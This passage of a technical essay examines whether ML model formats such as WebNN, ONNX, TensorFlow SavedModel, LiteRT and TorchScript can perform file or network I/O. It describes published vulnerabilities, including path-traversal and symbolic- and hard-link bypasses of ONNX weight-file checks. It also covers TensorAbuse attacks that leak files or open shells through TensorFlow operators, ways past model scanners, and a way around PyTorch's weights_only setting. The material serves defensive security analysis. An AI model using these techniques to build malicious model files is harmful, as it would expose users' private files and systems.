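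The two sides disagreed less than it seems. A WebNN graph has no loops, branches or file access, so it lacks much of what people expect from a scripting language. But an attacker doesn't need any of those in the graph to exploit a memory bug. They can choose the operators, the sizes and every weight, and use the page's JavaScript to try again thousands of times. The reviewer was right about security, and the group more or less conceded this through its changes.

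The browser compiles an attacker's graph, including its weights, before the page calls `dispatch`, and a bug in the compiler could be just as useful to the attacker as a bug in an operator. The current W3C draft therefore still claims too much for the builder. It argues that because the builder only constructs data, an attack is possible only when the page supplies data and runs the graph, so browser makers can concentrate on making `dispatch` safe. Much of the code that compiles and runs the graph comes from outside the browser, because browsers map WebNN calls to whatever native acceleration the device has (Ziade, 2025, *WebNN is the future of browsers AI*). Chrome's developers seem to agree that this is a risk. *Intent to Experiment* (Chromestatus, 2025) names the exposure of these platform libraries to malicious content as the main security risk. To defend against it, they run the code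 in a sandboxed process and test it with large numbers of random inputs.

### Threats that the specification leaves open

W3C's draft contains several notes about unfinished security work. The remaining tasks include documenting which operators are susceptible to out-of-bounds access, which the group agreed to do in January 2022, and investigating side channels. Because web pages share a processor, a malicious page might learn something about other pages by measuring how long its own calculations take. W3C expects real implementations to add enough random delay to make timing attacks impractical, but advises browser makers to test this.

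A third note concerns attacks on a particular processor. If a page could choose the processor, an attacker could pick one with a known flaw. WebNN lets the page state only a preference, such as low power use, and the browser may avoid a flawed processor. W3C considers this a partial solution.

A page can also use WebNN to slow down the whole computer. In June 2024, Appelquist (2024) asked, on behalf of W3C's architecture group, whether the specification should include denial-of-service requirements like those in WebGPU, the standard that gives pages access to graphics processors. The August 2026 draft refers to WebGPU for graphics processors, but leaves it to each browser to defend ordinary processors and AI accelerators.

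A proposed change could make the out-of-bounds problem harder to solve. Many language and image models need inputs of varying length, and WebNN's fixed shapes force developers to use slow workarounds. Hu presented a plan at a meeting on 13 August 2026, recorded in W3C's *WebML WG Teleconference* (2026), to let a page leave some dimensions open when it builds the graph. The browser would check only for basic errors at that point, such as mismatched number types, and would work out and check the shapes when the page supplies inputs. One new operator would reshape a tensor to dimensions given by the values in another tensor.

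Reilly Grant, a Chrome engineer, pointed out that the browser can't check such a shape in advance, because the graph determines it midway through the calculation. Hu replied that WebNN would compute the shapes itself before passing anything to the native library. If that works as intended, native code would still receive only shapes the browser has checked. But the browser would have to check correctly for every new combination of input sizes, whereas today it does most of the checking once. A test implementation has handled 56 real models. Grant was open to adding the feature to Chrome in stages, provided the group considered all possible security issues.

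### Browser support

No major browser supports WebNN by default. Web Platform DX's *WebNN* lists it as unavailable in Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari. Google, Intel and Microsoft have built an implementation together, and in December 2025 they planned an origin trial, in which websites can register to use an experimental feature with their ordinary visitors. The trial was due to start in Chrome 145, but the developers postponed it to version 146 because of serious bugs. Testers then found more problems in the beta release, and Grant (2026) announced a second delay without giving a new date. Grant did not say whether any of the bugs affected security.

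Chrome and Microsoft's Edge are due to ship WebNN together. Firefox's developers support the standard, and Kostiainen (2025) thanked a colleague for a Rust and Python implementation aimed at Firefox. Apple takes part in the working group but, as of December 2025, had made no public statement about implementing WebNN. The design has therefore had very little exposure to real attackers so far.

### Turning WebNN into a file format

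WebNN has no standard file format yet, but it may get one. At its March meeting, the working group discussed Tarek Ziadé's proposal for a text format for WebNN graphs, with the weights in a separate file. The participants were broadly in favour but made no decision. Ziadé's tool *webnn-graph* has an early version of the format, in which the core of the relu graph would be three lines: `p = matmul(W, x);`, `q = add(p, b);` and `y = relu(q);`.

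The safety of this format depends on which program checks the operators. Its grammar accepts any operator name and allows text as an argument, so a line that calls ReadFile on "passwords.txt" would be grammatically correct. The tool checks the structure of the graph but leaves most checks of what operators mean to the WebNN runtime, where the line would fail because WebNN has no such operator. A developer who connected the same files to another runtime with extra operators would lose this protection. Rafael Cintron of Microsoft suggested that the working group specify the format's operators itself so that implementations agree. That would also help security if runtimes refused all other operators.

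### How the two designs compare

PFA covers more of an application than WebNN does. Its operations range from adding two numbers to walking through an entire decision tree in one call, and they work on text, lists and records as well as numbers, so an author can put a model's preprocessing in the same restricted document as the model. WebNN operators work only on tensors of eight number types, so a page that runs a language model has to turn words into numbers in JavaScript, where none of WebNN's restrictions apply. However, WebNN's 95 operators are much easier to review than PFA's library, which includes statistics, text processing and whole families of models.

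WebNN has a clear advantage over PFA in limiting running time because it has no loops. Once the shapes are fixed, the amount of work in a graph is fixed and finite, though it may be enormous, and a browser could in principle estimate it before starting. A PFA host generally has to start the model and stop it if it takes too long.

WebNN is also stricter about state. A compiled graph can't change, so the web page has to keep any state between calls. PFA models can store state in cells and pools, which is useful for a model that keeps learning from a stream of data, but a model that does this isn't strictly side-effect-free.

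PFA's rules protect the organisation that runs the pipeline, which chooses the host program and can make it stricter. The Data Mining Group recommends, for example, that a host reject documents in which one write operation changes several cells, because this could cause a deadlock, where two processes wait for each other forever. In WebNN, the browser enforces the rules to protect the user from the website, which supplies both the model and the program that uses it. The graph cannot send the user's photos and recordings off the device, but the page's JavaScript has access to the same data and can send it anywhere the browser allows. The privacy benefit W3C claims, that this data never leaves the device, therefore holds only for the graph.

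## A side-effect-free graph that refers to outside files and operators: ONNX

Unlike WebNN, which is a strict graph language, ONNX also has a file format. Its specification also describes graphs as free of side effects. However, an ONNX file can refer to separately installed operators and to other files that hold its weights. Either kind of reference can invalidate the argument that the format is safe, and the references to files have led to a series of vulnerabilities.

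### What an ONNX file contains

An ONNX file holds a model, which consists of a graph and some information about it: the ONNX version, the tool that wrote the file, optional notes such as the author's name, and the operator sets that the graph uses. In simplified notation, the graph of the iris network looks like this:

```
input         x   float[1, 4]
initializers  W1  float[4, 8]    b1  float[8]
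              W2  float[8, 3]    b2  float[3]
nodes         p = MatMul(x, W1)
              q = Add(p, b1)
              r = Relu(q)
              s = MatMul(r, W2)
              y = Add(s, b2)
output        y   float[1, 3]
```

Initializers are tensors saved with the graph, usually the weights. The real file uses Protocol Buffers, a compact binary format for structured data.

A node contains the name of an operator, the names of its input and output tensors, and attributes, which stay constant while the model runs. An attribute can be a number, a tensor, text or a graph. ONNX uses graph attributes for branches and loops. `If` has two graphs and runs one of them, `Scan` runs its graph once for each row of a tensor, and `Loop` repeats its graph a set number of times or until a condition fails.

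An ONNX file can also define functions. For example, a function called `Layer` could be a multiplication followed by an addition. The runtime may replace each call to `Layer` with those two nodes, but ONNX also lets it use its own code for a function of that name, usually because this is faster. If the runtime has its own `Layer`, someone who reviews the function's body can't be sure what will run.

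ONNX defines two standard operator sets. The main one, `ai.onnx`, covers arithmetic, image transformations, neural-network layers and a little text handling. The other, `ai.onnx.ml`, covers older methods such as decision trees, along with some preprocessing. None of these tasks requires access to a file or a network. Each model imports a specific version of each set it uses, which fixes what the operators mean. According to ONNX, a model that imports version 12 of the main set gets `Add` as version 7 defined it, even though versions 13 and 14 changed the definition. A security review of one version therefore still applies after ONNX publishes the next.

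Unlike WebNN's tensors, ONNX tensors can hold text as well as numbers. The type system would allow an operator that takes a file name, so only the list of operators keeps file access out of the graph.

### What the specification requires

The specification describes a graph as a "side-effect-free computation", so a host program that runs the iris network twice on the same measurements should get the same scores. The only exceptions are operators that generate random numbers, which may keep the generator's state between runs.

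The specification provides no way to enforce the absence of side effects. It marks binding rules with words such as MUST, but the sentence about side effects has no such word. The format for operator definitions has fields for the name, version, status and a prose description, but none for side effects. An operator that wrote to the disk would contradict the specification, but a program couldn't detect this from the operator's definition. This hardly matters for the standard operators, which people can review once, but it matters more for custom operators, which can come from anyone.

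### Operators from outside the standard

Every model must list the operator sets it relies on. A domain and a version number identify each set. The domain is usually an organisation's web address with its parts in reverse order, such as `com.example.tools`. A runtime must reject any model that imports a set the runtime lacks.

The model file doesn't contain the operator's code. The specification provides for separate documents that define operator sets, but these would only describe the operators, and the ONNX project knows of no implementation that reads them. The code has to reach the runtime another way. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for running ONNX models, has an interface for this, documented in *Custom operators*. A developer writes the operator as a C++ class and compiles it into a shared library, which the host program registers with ONNX Runtime before loading the model. The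 operator can then do anything the host program can do.

An attacker who controls only the model file can't install a library, but can call any operator the host has registered and choose its arguments. The same limit gives very little protection with pickle, because Python includes functions for running commands, but ONNX's standard operator sets have no equivalent. The danger arises when a host registers an operator for its own models, such as one that loads a dictionary from a given path, and then opens an untrusted model with the same settings.

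ONNX Runtime also has built-in "contrib" operators, which are outside the official list and need no registration. Anyone who wants to confirm that the runtime's operators do no I/O has to review these too. A separate library, ONNX Runtime Extensions, adds operators that prepare audio, images and text for a model.

Passing ONNX's model checker doesn't show that a model is free of custom operators. By default, the checker examines only the built-in domains, so a call to an operator in `com.example.tools` doesn't by itself make a model fail.

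ONNX Runtime used to have a Python operator, PyOp, that gave the file much more control. It ran Python code as one node of a graph, and the node's attributes named the module and class to use, similar to the import instruction in pickle. ONNX Runtime's *How to use the Python Operator (PyOp)* advised developers to consider the security risks before using it in production. The risk was somewhat limited because PyOp worked only if the user had built ONNX Runtime with a special option and had the named module installed.

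ONNX Runtime no longer supports PyOp. Sun's *Delete pyop* removed the build option because the code didn't work with the latest version of NumPy, Python's main library for arrays, and only one automated build still used it. Security wasn't among the stated reasons. Developers can still write operators in Python with the Extensions library, but the model can call only the Python function that the host program registers. ONNX Runtime's *Creating custom operators using Python functions* recommends this for quick tests before writing the operator in C++.

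### Weights in separate files

A single Protocol Buffers file can't be larger than 2 GiB, which is enough for about 537 million weights of four bytes each. Larger models need separate weight files. Besides the path of the file, the entry for each tensor may give a starting position, a length and a checksum. If the iris network kept its weights in a second file, the entries would be:

| Tensor | File | First byte | Length in bytes |
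|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | iris.bin | 0 | 128 |
| b1 | iris.bin | 128 | 32 |
| W2 | iris.bin | 160 | 96 |
| b2 | iris.bin | 256 | 12 |

The author of the model chooses all of these values. If an attacker replaces iris.bin with the path of a private file, a loader that does not check the path will read that file as weights, and the graph can return them as its output. The similar weakness in PFA exposes only JSON and Avro files, but ONNX weights are raw bytes, so any file can be read as a list of small whole numbers. The checksum does not prevent this, because it is optional and the attacker would supply it anyway.

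As with PFA, the attacker also has to see the model's output, which could happen if a company lets customers upload models and then query them. If a user runs a downloaded model on a laptop and keeps the results private, the attacker learns nothing.

The earliest version of this attack used "..", which means the parent folder in a path. A path with enough of these can reach any file on the disk. GitLab's *CVE-2022-25882* (2023) reports that ONNX accepted such paths before version 1.13.0. (A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue.) Later versions rejected absolute paths and any path containing "..", but a path that looks harmless can still lead to a file somewhere else.

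### How links got past the check

A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file. A program that opens the link normally gets the other file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) explains how symbolic links bypassed ONNX's check. After rejecting suspicious paths, the loader checked that the path led to a regular file, but the function it used for this follows links. A link to a private file therefore passed the check if the private file was a regular file, and the loader then read that file into a tensor.

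A hard link is a second name for the same file, so there is no pointer to follow, and both names look like ordinary files. ONNX's loading function checked for symbolic links but missed hard links, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The function could have detected them from the number of names the operating system records for each file, but OSV's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* (2026) notes that the code never checked this number.

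ONNX version 1.21.0 fixed both problems, along with the flaw in a third entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026), which also describes reading files through a symbolic link. All three entries became public on 1 April 2026. The two entries about symbolic links describe practically the same flaw, but CVE-2026-27489 has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 and CVE-2026-34447 only 5.5. The scores use different versions of the scoring system and are based on different victims. The higher score is for an attack over a network that requires no action from the victim, as on a server that opens customers' models automatically, while the lower score is for an attack that requires a user to open the model on their own computer. The hard-link flaw has a score of 4.7, partly because it is harder to exploit.

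In each case the attacker needs a link in the model's folder, and a single downloaded `.onnx` file can't create one. But people often download a whole folder, and archives and Git repositories can contain symbolic links. Hard links are more difficult to deliver, since Git doesn't store them and they work only within one disk volume.

### The four-layer defence

ONNX's *External Data Security* describes the protection that the developers have since adopted for reading weights:

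1. The loader works out where the path really leads, following every link and every "..", and checks that the result is inside the model's folder. This also catches a link in the middle of a path, such as a subfolder that is really a link to somewhere else.
2. It rejects a file that is itself a symbolic link, even if the target is inside the folder.
3. It opens the file in a way that prevents a last-minute switch. Recent versions of Linux can check the path for links and open the file in a single step, and recent versions of macOS and FreeBSD have something similar. On other systems the loader opens the file first and then confirms that it is the one it checked.
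4. It rejects any file with more than one hard link.

The loader applies layers 1, 2 and 4 before it opens the file. On their own, these layers would leave a short interval in which another program could replace the approved file with a link. Layer 3 is meant to close this gap, and also recounts the hard links after the file is open.

GitLab's *GHSA-q56x-g2fj-4rj6* (2026) reports that an attacker could use a link to make ONNX overwrite one of the victim's files when saving a model. ONNX now applies layers 1 and 3 to saving as well, but skips the other two because the file may not exist yet.

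The known limitations are fairly small. On systems with case-insensitive file names, the loader may reject a harmless file. The test suite skips the link tests on Windows, so there is less evidence that the defence works there.

A bigger weakness is that the loader will still open any ordinary file inside the model's folder. If somebody saves a stranger's model in their Downloads folder, the model can make the loader read other files there as weights, provided the attacker guesses their names. Keeping each downloaded model in its own folder is safer.

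The ONNX developers also had to restrict the other values that describe an outside file. These are pairs of text strings, such as "length" and "128". The Python loader used to copy every pair into an internal object without checking the name, so an attacker could overwrite the object's class. A negative length made the loader read to the end of the file, and an enormous one could use up the computer's memory. The loader now accepts only five names, rejects negative numbers, and compares the position and length with the file's size.

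### Other programs have their own rules

The four layers protect people who load a model with the `onnx` package. Other software that opens ONNX files needs its own checks, and developers have made different choices.

The onnx-ir library, for inspecting and modifying models, allows a symbolic link if its target is inside the model's folder. The ONNX project explains that people legitimately use such links to share weight files, and a link that stays inside the folder can't expose anything outside it. onnx-ir rejects hard links, but it doesn't yet have the safe opening step, so another program could still switch the file after the check.

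onnx-ir is closer to the ideal loader than the `onnx` package in one respect: it doesn't open a weight file until a program reads the tensor's values, so it can parse a stranger's model without touching any other file. But it checks paths only if the program specifies the model's folder. By default that setting is empty, which turns off all the checks. This is convenient for developers who build their own models, but poor for anyone who opens other people's.

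ONNX Runtime had no such path check of its own until December 2025, when *Address security issue of loading arbitrary files as external data* (yuslepukhin, 2025) added one. The check rejected absolute paths and any path that led outside the model's folder. Within two months, users complained that they could no longer load large models from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's software keeps downloaded files in one folder and fills another with symbolic links to them, which the check could not distinguish from an attack. yuslepukhin, an ONNX Runtime developer, replied that reverting the change was "not an option". In February 2026, *Enable Robust Symlink Support for External Data (HF Cache Support)* (tianleiwu, 2026) relaxed the rule to also allow weights in the folder that holds the real model file.

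The check didn't cover every way of loading a model. ONNX Runtime's *Fix validation for external data paths for models loaded from bytes* closed a gap for host programs that read the model file themselves and pass its contents to the runtime. ONNX Runtime's *Validate sparse tensor external file paths* did the same for sparse tensors, which store mostly zero data compactly. In the code for TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running models on its processors, a node attribute could contain the path of another model file. According to a change description on SemanticDiff, developers had deliberately turned off the path check there.

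An independent runtime called tract repeated the original mistake. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Tract-Onnx package* (2026) reports that tract appended the path given in the model file to the model's folder without checking it, so a private file could end up in the model's output. These are all separate programming errors, but the format is their common cause. As long as a model may contain a path, everyone who writes a loader has to get the same difficult check right on every route by which a model can enter the program.

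### What the ONNX project and scikit-learn say about security

In February 2026, ONNX (2026) drafted a *Security Assurance Case*, which sets out why users can trust the software. It lists a malicious model file that runs code as a critical threat of medium likelihood. In response, it claims that the ONNX package never runs shell commands, needs no network access and opens only explicitly specified files. It also claims that every model is validated when it is loaded, unless the user turns this off. The draft covers only the core package. It excludes ONNX Runtime and all other inference engines, which are the software that most often runs graphs from untrusted sources.

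The August version of ONNX (2026) withdraws the February draft's claim about validation. Loading a model doesn't run the checker. Users have to request it, and a model that passes may still contain nodes that break the specification. The February draft also said that the loader rejects unknown fields in the file, but according to the August version it accepts and keeps them. The August version is more believable because the description of the external-data attacks also says that they work during loading, without any call to the checker.

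In the August version, the package's remaining aims are to parse, validate and convert untrusted files without memory errors, and to keep weight files within the model's folder. The developers don't promise to prevent a model from using up memory or processor time. The package includes a simple runtime, written to clarify what the operators mean, but the developers don't yet consider it safe for production use on untrusted inputs. Since February, they have begun testing the loader and checker with large numbers of malformed files, but the tests don't cover this runtime yet.

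scikit-learn's *Model persistence* nevertheless lists ONNX as the "most secure option" for saving a model. The ranking is reasonable, because it compares ONNX with skops and three methods based on pickle. A malicious pickle can run any program by design, whereas an attacker who uses ONNX needs a custom operator, a mistake in a path check or a bug in the runtime. But it is only a ranking, and the same page recommends running ONNX models in a sandbox, since they can represent arbitrary computations and could exploit the computer's memory or processing power.

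scikit-learn's example also shows how easily users can miss these problems. It reads an ONNX file into memory and passes the bytes to ONNX Runtime, which is the route on which ONNX Runtime had failed to check properly for "..". ONNX Runtime included the fix in version 1.24.3. The example is harmless for people who load their own models, but someone who copied it to open a stranger's model with an older version could have exposed private files.

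### Settings under which the argument holds

Whether an ONNX file can cause I/O depends on the host program's settings as much as on the format. The five premises fare as follows:

| Premise | When it holds for ONNX |
|---|---|
| The set of operators is fixed | The host registers no custom operators, and the runtime rejects unknown ones |
| Each operator only turns tensors into tensors | Very probably for the standard operators, apart from the state of random-number generators; the runtime's extra operators need a separate review |
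| Combining operators gives no new access | Always, if the first two premises hold |
| The loader only parses | The file contains all its weights, or the host opens the weight files itself |
| The runtime works correctly | Depends on the runtime and its version |

Before running a model, a cautious host can read its list of imported operator sets and refuse it if it uses any domain except the two standard ones. The host should make an exception for functions defined in the file, but apply the same test to the operators inside them. This check will also reject some harmless models that use ONNX Runtime's extra operators.

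For models under 2 GiB, the fourth premise is just as easy to guarantee, because the host can refuse any file that refers to outside weights. Larger models take more work. ONNX lets a graph take its weights as ordinary inputs, so the host can choose and read the weight file itself and pass in the tensors, without the loader having to follow a path from the model. A host that can't do this should at least use a current loader and keep each model in its own folder with nothing private in it.

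No setting can guarantee the fifth premise. ONNX Runtime 1.24.3 also fixed memory errors in several operators, including the image-resizing operator. At least one of these errors let the runtime write outside the memory allocated for a tensor. ONNX Runtime 1.29.0, released in August 2026, again includes security fixes for paths and memory bounds. A graph made entirely of standard operators can reach bugs like these, so scikit-learn's advice to use a sandbox is sound even for a host that has closed every other route.

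## A graph language whose operators do I/O: TensorFlow SavedModel

A malicious model in SavedModel, the graph format of Google's machine-learning framework TensorFlow, can reach a private file using only TensorFlow's standard operators, some of which read files, write files and contact other computers. A malicious ONNX model would need a custom operator, a faulty path check or a bug in the runtime. The argument for side-effect-free formats rests on the premises that a file can name only operators from a fixed list and that every operator on the list only turns tensors into tensors. SavedModel satisfies the first premise if the host program installs no custom operators, but it fails the second.

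### What a SavedModel stores

A SavedModel is a folder. For the iris network, it would contain a graph file in Protocol Buffers, the format ONNX also uses, and a subfolder with the weights. A model that handles text might have another subfolder with its vocabulary.

People usually create the graph by recording a Python function. TensorFlow runs the function once with placeholder tensors and records each operator it calls. Suppose the function for the iris network reads a file called notes.txt. If it uses Python's own `open`, Python reads the file once, on the developer's computer, and the graph doesn't include the read. If it uses TensorFlow's file-reading function, the graph gains a node called `ReadFile`, and TensorFlow tries to read notes.txt on the user's computer every time the model runs.

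JFrog gives two examples of how an attacker could use this. In one, the model reads the operating system's list of user accounts and returns it as output. In the other, the model overwrites the file that lists the keys that permit remote login, then returns its input plus two, as a harmless model might. Both attacks happen at inference, when the host program calls the recorded function. Loading a SavedModel can also run parts of the graph, since TensorFlow has to restore the weights and fill any lookup tables.

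### Why the operators are there

TensorFlow's designers wanted one graph language for both training and inference, including training on large clusters. Training involves a lot of I/O. If a Python program read each batch of examples from disk, a fast processor could spend much of its time waiting. TensorFlow therefore lets developers put the whole input pipeline in the graph, where compiled code reads, decodes and shuffles the next examples while the processor works on the current ones.

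Training a large model can also take weeks, and machines can fail during that time. The graph language has operators that periodically save the weights to disk, in files called checkpoints, and restore them after a crash. When a job runs on many machines, other operators send tensors between them, and some make remote procedure calls (RPCs), which run a function on another computer and return the result.

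Someone who downloads a finished iris classifier needs almost none of this. But the inference graph is in the same language as the training graph, so its author can use all the same operators.

### TensorFlow's own advice

TensorFlow's security policy, *Using TensorFlow Securely*, has a section headed "TensorFlow models are programs" and equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. It tells users to assume that a process which loads an untrusted graph "effectively executes arbitrary code", and to run such models in a sandbox. TensorFlow's developers know of no good way to detect malicious models.

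TensorFlow's security guidance treats untrusted models and untrusted data differently. A trusted model can process PNG images, WAV recordings or CSV tables from anyone without a sandbox. Video needs a sandbox because the code that decodes it has a worse security record. A checkpoint, the file that stores a model's weights, can also be dangerous in unusual cases. If trusted code stores a file path as one of the model's variables, an attacker who replaces the checkpoint can change which file the code opens.

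Under this policy, a graph that reads a private file doesn't exploit a vulnerability, because the developers recognise vulnerabilities only in uses they describe as safe. ONNX's developers treated the same result as a bug and released a fix. TensorFlow's position is reasonable for a language in which file access is a feature, but it means users can't expect a fix.

Security companies give less consistent advice. In *Deep dive into the abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) call SavedModel inherently more secure than pickle, partly because it doesn't directly run arbitrary Python code. Their employer, Palo Alto Networks, recommends avoiding SavedModel if possible. Both can be right, since pickle is so insecure that a safer format can still be dangerous, and an attacker who can overwrite the login file has little need to run Python directly.

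### TensorAbuse

In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic search for operators that an attacker could use, and named the resulting attack TensorAbuse. An attacker can use a TensorFlow function only if it is persistent, meaning it leaves an operator in the saved model, as `ReadFile` does and Python's `open` does not. The researchers developed one technique to find persistent functions and another that uses a large language model to analyse and classify what each can do. This analysis matters because a function may access files even if its name and main purpose don't suggest it.

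In TensorFlow 2.15.0 they found 1,083 persistent functions with five main capabilities. The dangerous ones include file access and network messaging. WebNN, by comparison, has about 95 operators in total. Zhu and colleagues used only 20 of the 1,083, fewer than 2%, to build five attack primitives, the basic actions from which an attacker can assemble something larger. From these they built four complete attacks:

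- IP exposure reveals the victim's internet address.
- File leak sends the attacker a private file.
- Arbitrary code execution runs a program of the attacker's choice.
- Shell access gives the attacker a command line on the victim's computer.

Zhu and colleagues tested the scanning services of Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub (Google's library of shared models) and ModelScan (Protect AI's open-source scanner), and none detected any of the four. They reported this to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan, and were still working with them when the paper appeared.

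These four TensorFlow attacks are demonstrations, but other researchers have reproduced them. Digregorio and colleagues ran all four and detected them by tracing system calls. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, also ran them and detected them in a similar way.

There is little sign that real attackers have used SavedModel this way. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and confirmed 41 as malicious. Most were pickle or PyTorch files, and none was a TensorFlow model. However, only about 1,200 of the scanned models (0.8%) were TensorFlow or Keras, so the scan could easily have missed a rare attack. An attacker who wants many victims also has good reason to choose a more popular format.

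### Operators that do I/O as a by-product

Nabeel and Starov covered much of the same ground with TensorFlow 2.18.0. Their system is an agent, a language model that repeatedly plans a step, calls a tool and reads the result. One tool picks out the functions that persist in a saved model. Another judges whether a function can read a file, write a file, send data over a network or receive it. The agent can also consult TensorFlow's documentation and search the web, which helps it notice when I/O isn't a function's obvious purpose. They checked a sample of its findings by hand:

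| Operator | Ordinary use | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| `FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2` | Reads training data in records of equal length | Reads a file |
| `InitializeTableFromTextFile` | Fills a lookup table, such as a vocabulary | Reads a file of keys and values |
| `SaveSlices` | Saves tensors | Writes a file |
| `PrintV2` | Prints a tensor for debugging | Appends to a file |
| `RpcClient` and `RpcCall` | Call a function on another machine | Exchange data with the attacker's server |
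| `DebugIdentity` | Passes a tensor through and copies it to a debugger | Sends data to the attacker's server |

`DebugIdentity` returns its input unchanged, which exactly matches its mathematical definition, but it also does I/O by sending a copy of the input to whatever address the graph contains.

Nabeel and Starov don't report how many such operators the agent found or how often it was wrong. Their work therefore adds examples to the earlier study but doesn't improve the estimate of how many operators are dangerous. They also say the language model sometimes failed to write working code for such obscure functions, and they recommend that a person check the code.

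The two attacks printed in their paper need that check as well. The first is meant to read a secret file and send it to a server. One operator opens the file as a dataset, a Python function collects the contents into a string, and an RPC operator sends the string. They call the Python function through `py_function`, a TensorFlow operator that calls back into Python. But TensorFlow's documentation warns that the saved graph doesn't contain the function's body. On the victim's computer, the node would have no function to call, and the attack would stop before sending the file. Somebody who saved and reloaded the model within one Python session might not notice, because the function would still be in memory.

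The second attack is meant to download a malicious script and save it in the user's home folder. It uses `py_function` to unpack the server's reply, so it would fail in the same way. It probably wouldn't get that far, because it passes a tensor to an ordinary Python path-joining function, which accepts only text. This should cause an error while the author is still recording the graph.

These mistakes don't make SavedModel any safer. TensorFlow has operators that step through a dataset inside the graph, so an attacker doesn't need the Python function. The second attack does show how writing a file can lead to code execution without an operator that runs programs. Nabeel and Starov suggest adding the script to the settings a command line reads when it starts, then waiting for the victim to open one.

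### Why a list of forbidden operators fails

A scanner could reject any model whose graph contains a dangerous operator. ModelScan does this for `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. EnigmaConsultant's *ModelScan bypass* reports that these were still the only two names on ModelScan's list of unsafe TensorFlow operators in version 0.8.8. None of the operators in the table above is on that list.

Ali and Case retested the TensorAbuse attacks with the same version of ModelScan and got a slightly different result. It flagged two of the four, file leak and shell access, because their graphs contained RPC operators. Both reports could be correct if ModelScan also flags operators it doesn't recognise, since the RPC operators are in an experimental package. Another scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all four attacks for containing operators that save or restore checkpoints. But harmless models with the same operators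 produced identical warnings, so the warnings don't show that a model is malicious. TensorFlow normally includes checkpoint operators in a SavedModel to restore the model's own weights.

A longer block-list would catch more attacks, but whoever maintains it would have to find every operator that does I/O among more than a thousand, including those whose names suggest something else. Someone who judged 99% of the 1,083 functions correctly would still get about 11 wrong, and the TensorAbuse attacks needed only 20. The list would also go out of date, because TensorFlow gives new versions of an operator new names. A block on `DebugIdentity` would not stop `DebugIdentityV3`, which Ali and Case mention as one of the TensorAbuse operators.

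An allow-list of pure operators rejects any operator that isn't on it. If someone forgets a pure operator or TensorFlow adds a new one, the checker rejects some harmless models, and their users complain. When a block-list omits a dangerous operator, nobody may notice until an attacker uses it. An allow-list can still contain a mistake, and a hurried reviewer might well accept `DebugIdentity`. But reviewers only have to check the operators that models need, and can leave out any that they don't fully understand.

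Zhu and colleagues proposed finding a model's exploitable operators and checking how it uses them by inspecting their parameters, such as file paths and network addresses. This could distinguish a model that opens its own vocabulary file from one that opens a password file. It works less well when the graph computes the path as it runs. For example, Nabeel and Starov's second attack uses an operator that lists the folders on the victim's computer, so the final path is not in the model file.

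Nabeel and Starov propose giving the graph to a language model. It would look first for operators that can do I/O, then for suspicious sequences, such as listing a folder, reading a file and sending data, and finally assess whether the author meant harm. They report no tests of this scanner and still recommend a sandbox. An allow-list doesn't require judging intent, but it rejects every model that does I/O for a good reason.

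### What a side-effect-free subset would leave out

The iris network would pass an allow-list of pure operators, since it only multiplies, adds and replaces negative values with zero. The core of most neural networks would pass too. The list would exclude operators that read training data, coordinate several machines, print, or send copies of data to a debugger, none of which a finished model needs. It would also have to exclude `py_function`, whose effects depend on the Python function it calls.

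Three other exclusions would affect ordinary models. The subset would have to exclude the checkpoint operators, and since most SavedModels contain them, a checker that only compared operator names would reject nearly everything. The loader could instead read the weights itself from a fixed place in the model's folder and pass them to the graph as tensors. The subset would also exclude operators that read vocabulary files, so models that look up words would need the vocabulary inside the graph. A strict subset would also forbid a model to change its own variables during inference, so that it couldn't carry data from one user to another.

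As with ONNX, the checker would have to apply the list to any functions, branches and loops inside the model as well as to the main graph.

This would leave a language much like the standard part of ONNX, but with a weaker guarantee for the fifth premise, that the runtime works correctly. TensorFlow's developers treat a memory error in an operator as a security problem only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless, production-quality model. A bug that needs a specially built graph doesn't qualify, even if the graph contains only arithmetic. Anyone who relied on the subset to run strangers' models would depend on fixes that the developers haven't promised to make, so would still need the sandbox.

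### LiteRT as a test

LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, is Google's format and runtime for phones and other small devices. It has its own built-in operators, far fewer than TensorFlow's, designed to run finished models. It is therefore a fair approximation of the subset described above, and its use on phones suggests that much practical work doesn't need TensorFlow's I/O operators.

However, developers can extend the built-in set by writing custom operators or letting LiteRT run standard TensorFlow operators. Palo Alto Networks warns that the TensorFlow operators include `ReadFile`, which could let a LiteRT model read any file that the host program can.

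The same LiteRT file can therefore be harmless in one app and dangerous in another. A model that calls `ReadFile` can't run in an app with only the built-in operators, but it may run in one whose developer added TensorFlow's operators to support a single trusted model. ONNX has the same weakness when a host registers custom operators, but an attacker may have to guess what a company's private operators do, whereas TensorFlow's are public. A host can protect itself by listing the operators in each file before running it and rejecting the file if any aren't built in. The built-in operators would still be worth reviewing.

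### The same fault in TorchScript

TorchScript, an older way of compiling PyTorch models, saves the calculation with the weights so that the model can run without its original Python code. It has the same fault as SavedModel. According to a third-party summary of *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, researchers at Alibaba Cloud found that among TorchScript's more than 2,000 built-in operators, `save` could write any file and `from_file` could read one.

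The discovery was more serious because it showed a way around `weights_only=True`, the trusted setting that makes PyTorch use its restricted pickle loader. PyTorch handled TorchScript files with separate code that the loader's allow-list didn't cover. The researchers reported that they could run code through vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, two widely used programs for running language models. They also found a memory error in the same part of PyTorch.

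OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) confirms the main result, that a malicious model could run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with `weights_only=True`. Version 2.6.0 fixed this. In the original advisory, which Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces, Ji'an Zhou pointed out that PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe. OSV's entry doesn't name the operators, so that detail rests on the account of the talk. It is easy to believe, though, because PyTorch's Python interface has functions called `save` and `from_file` that write and read files.

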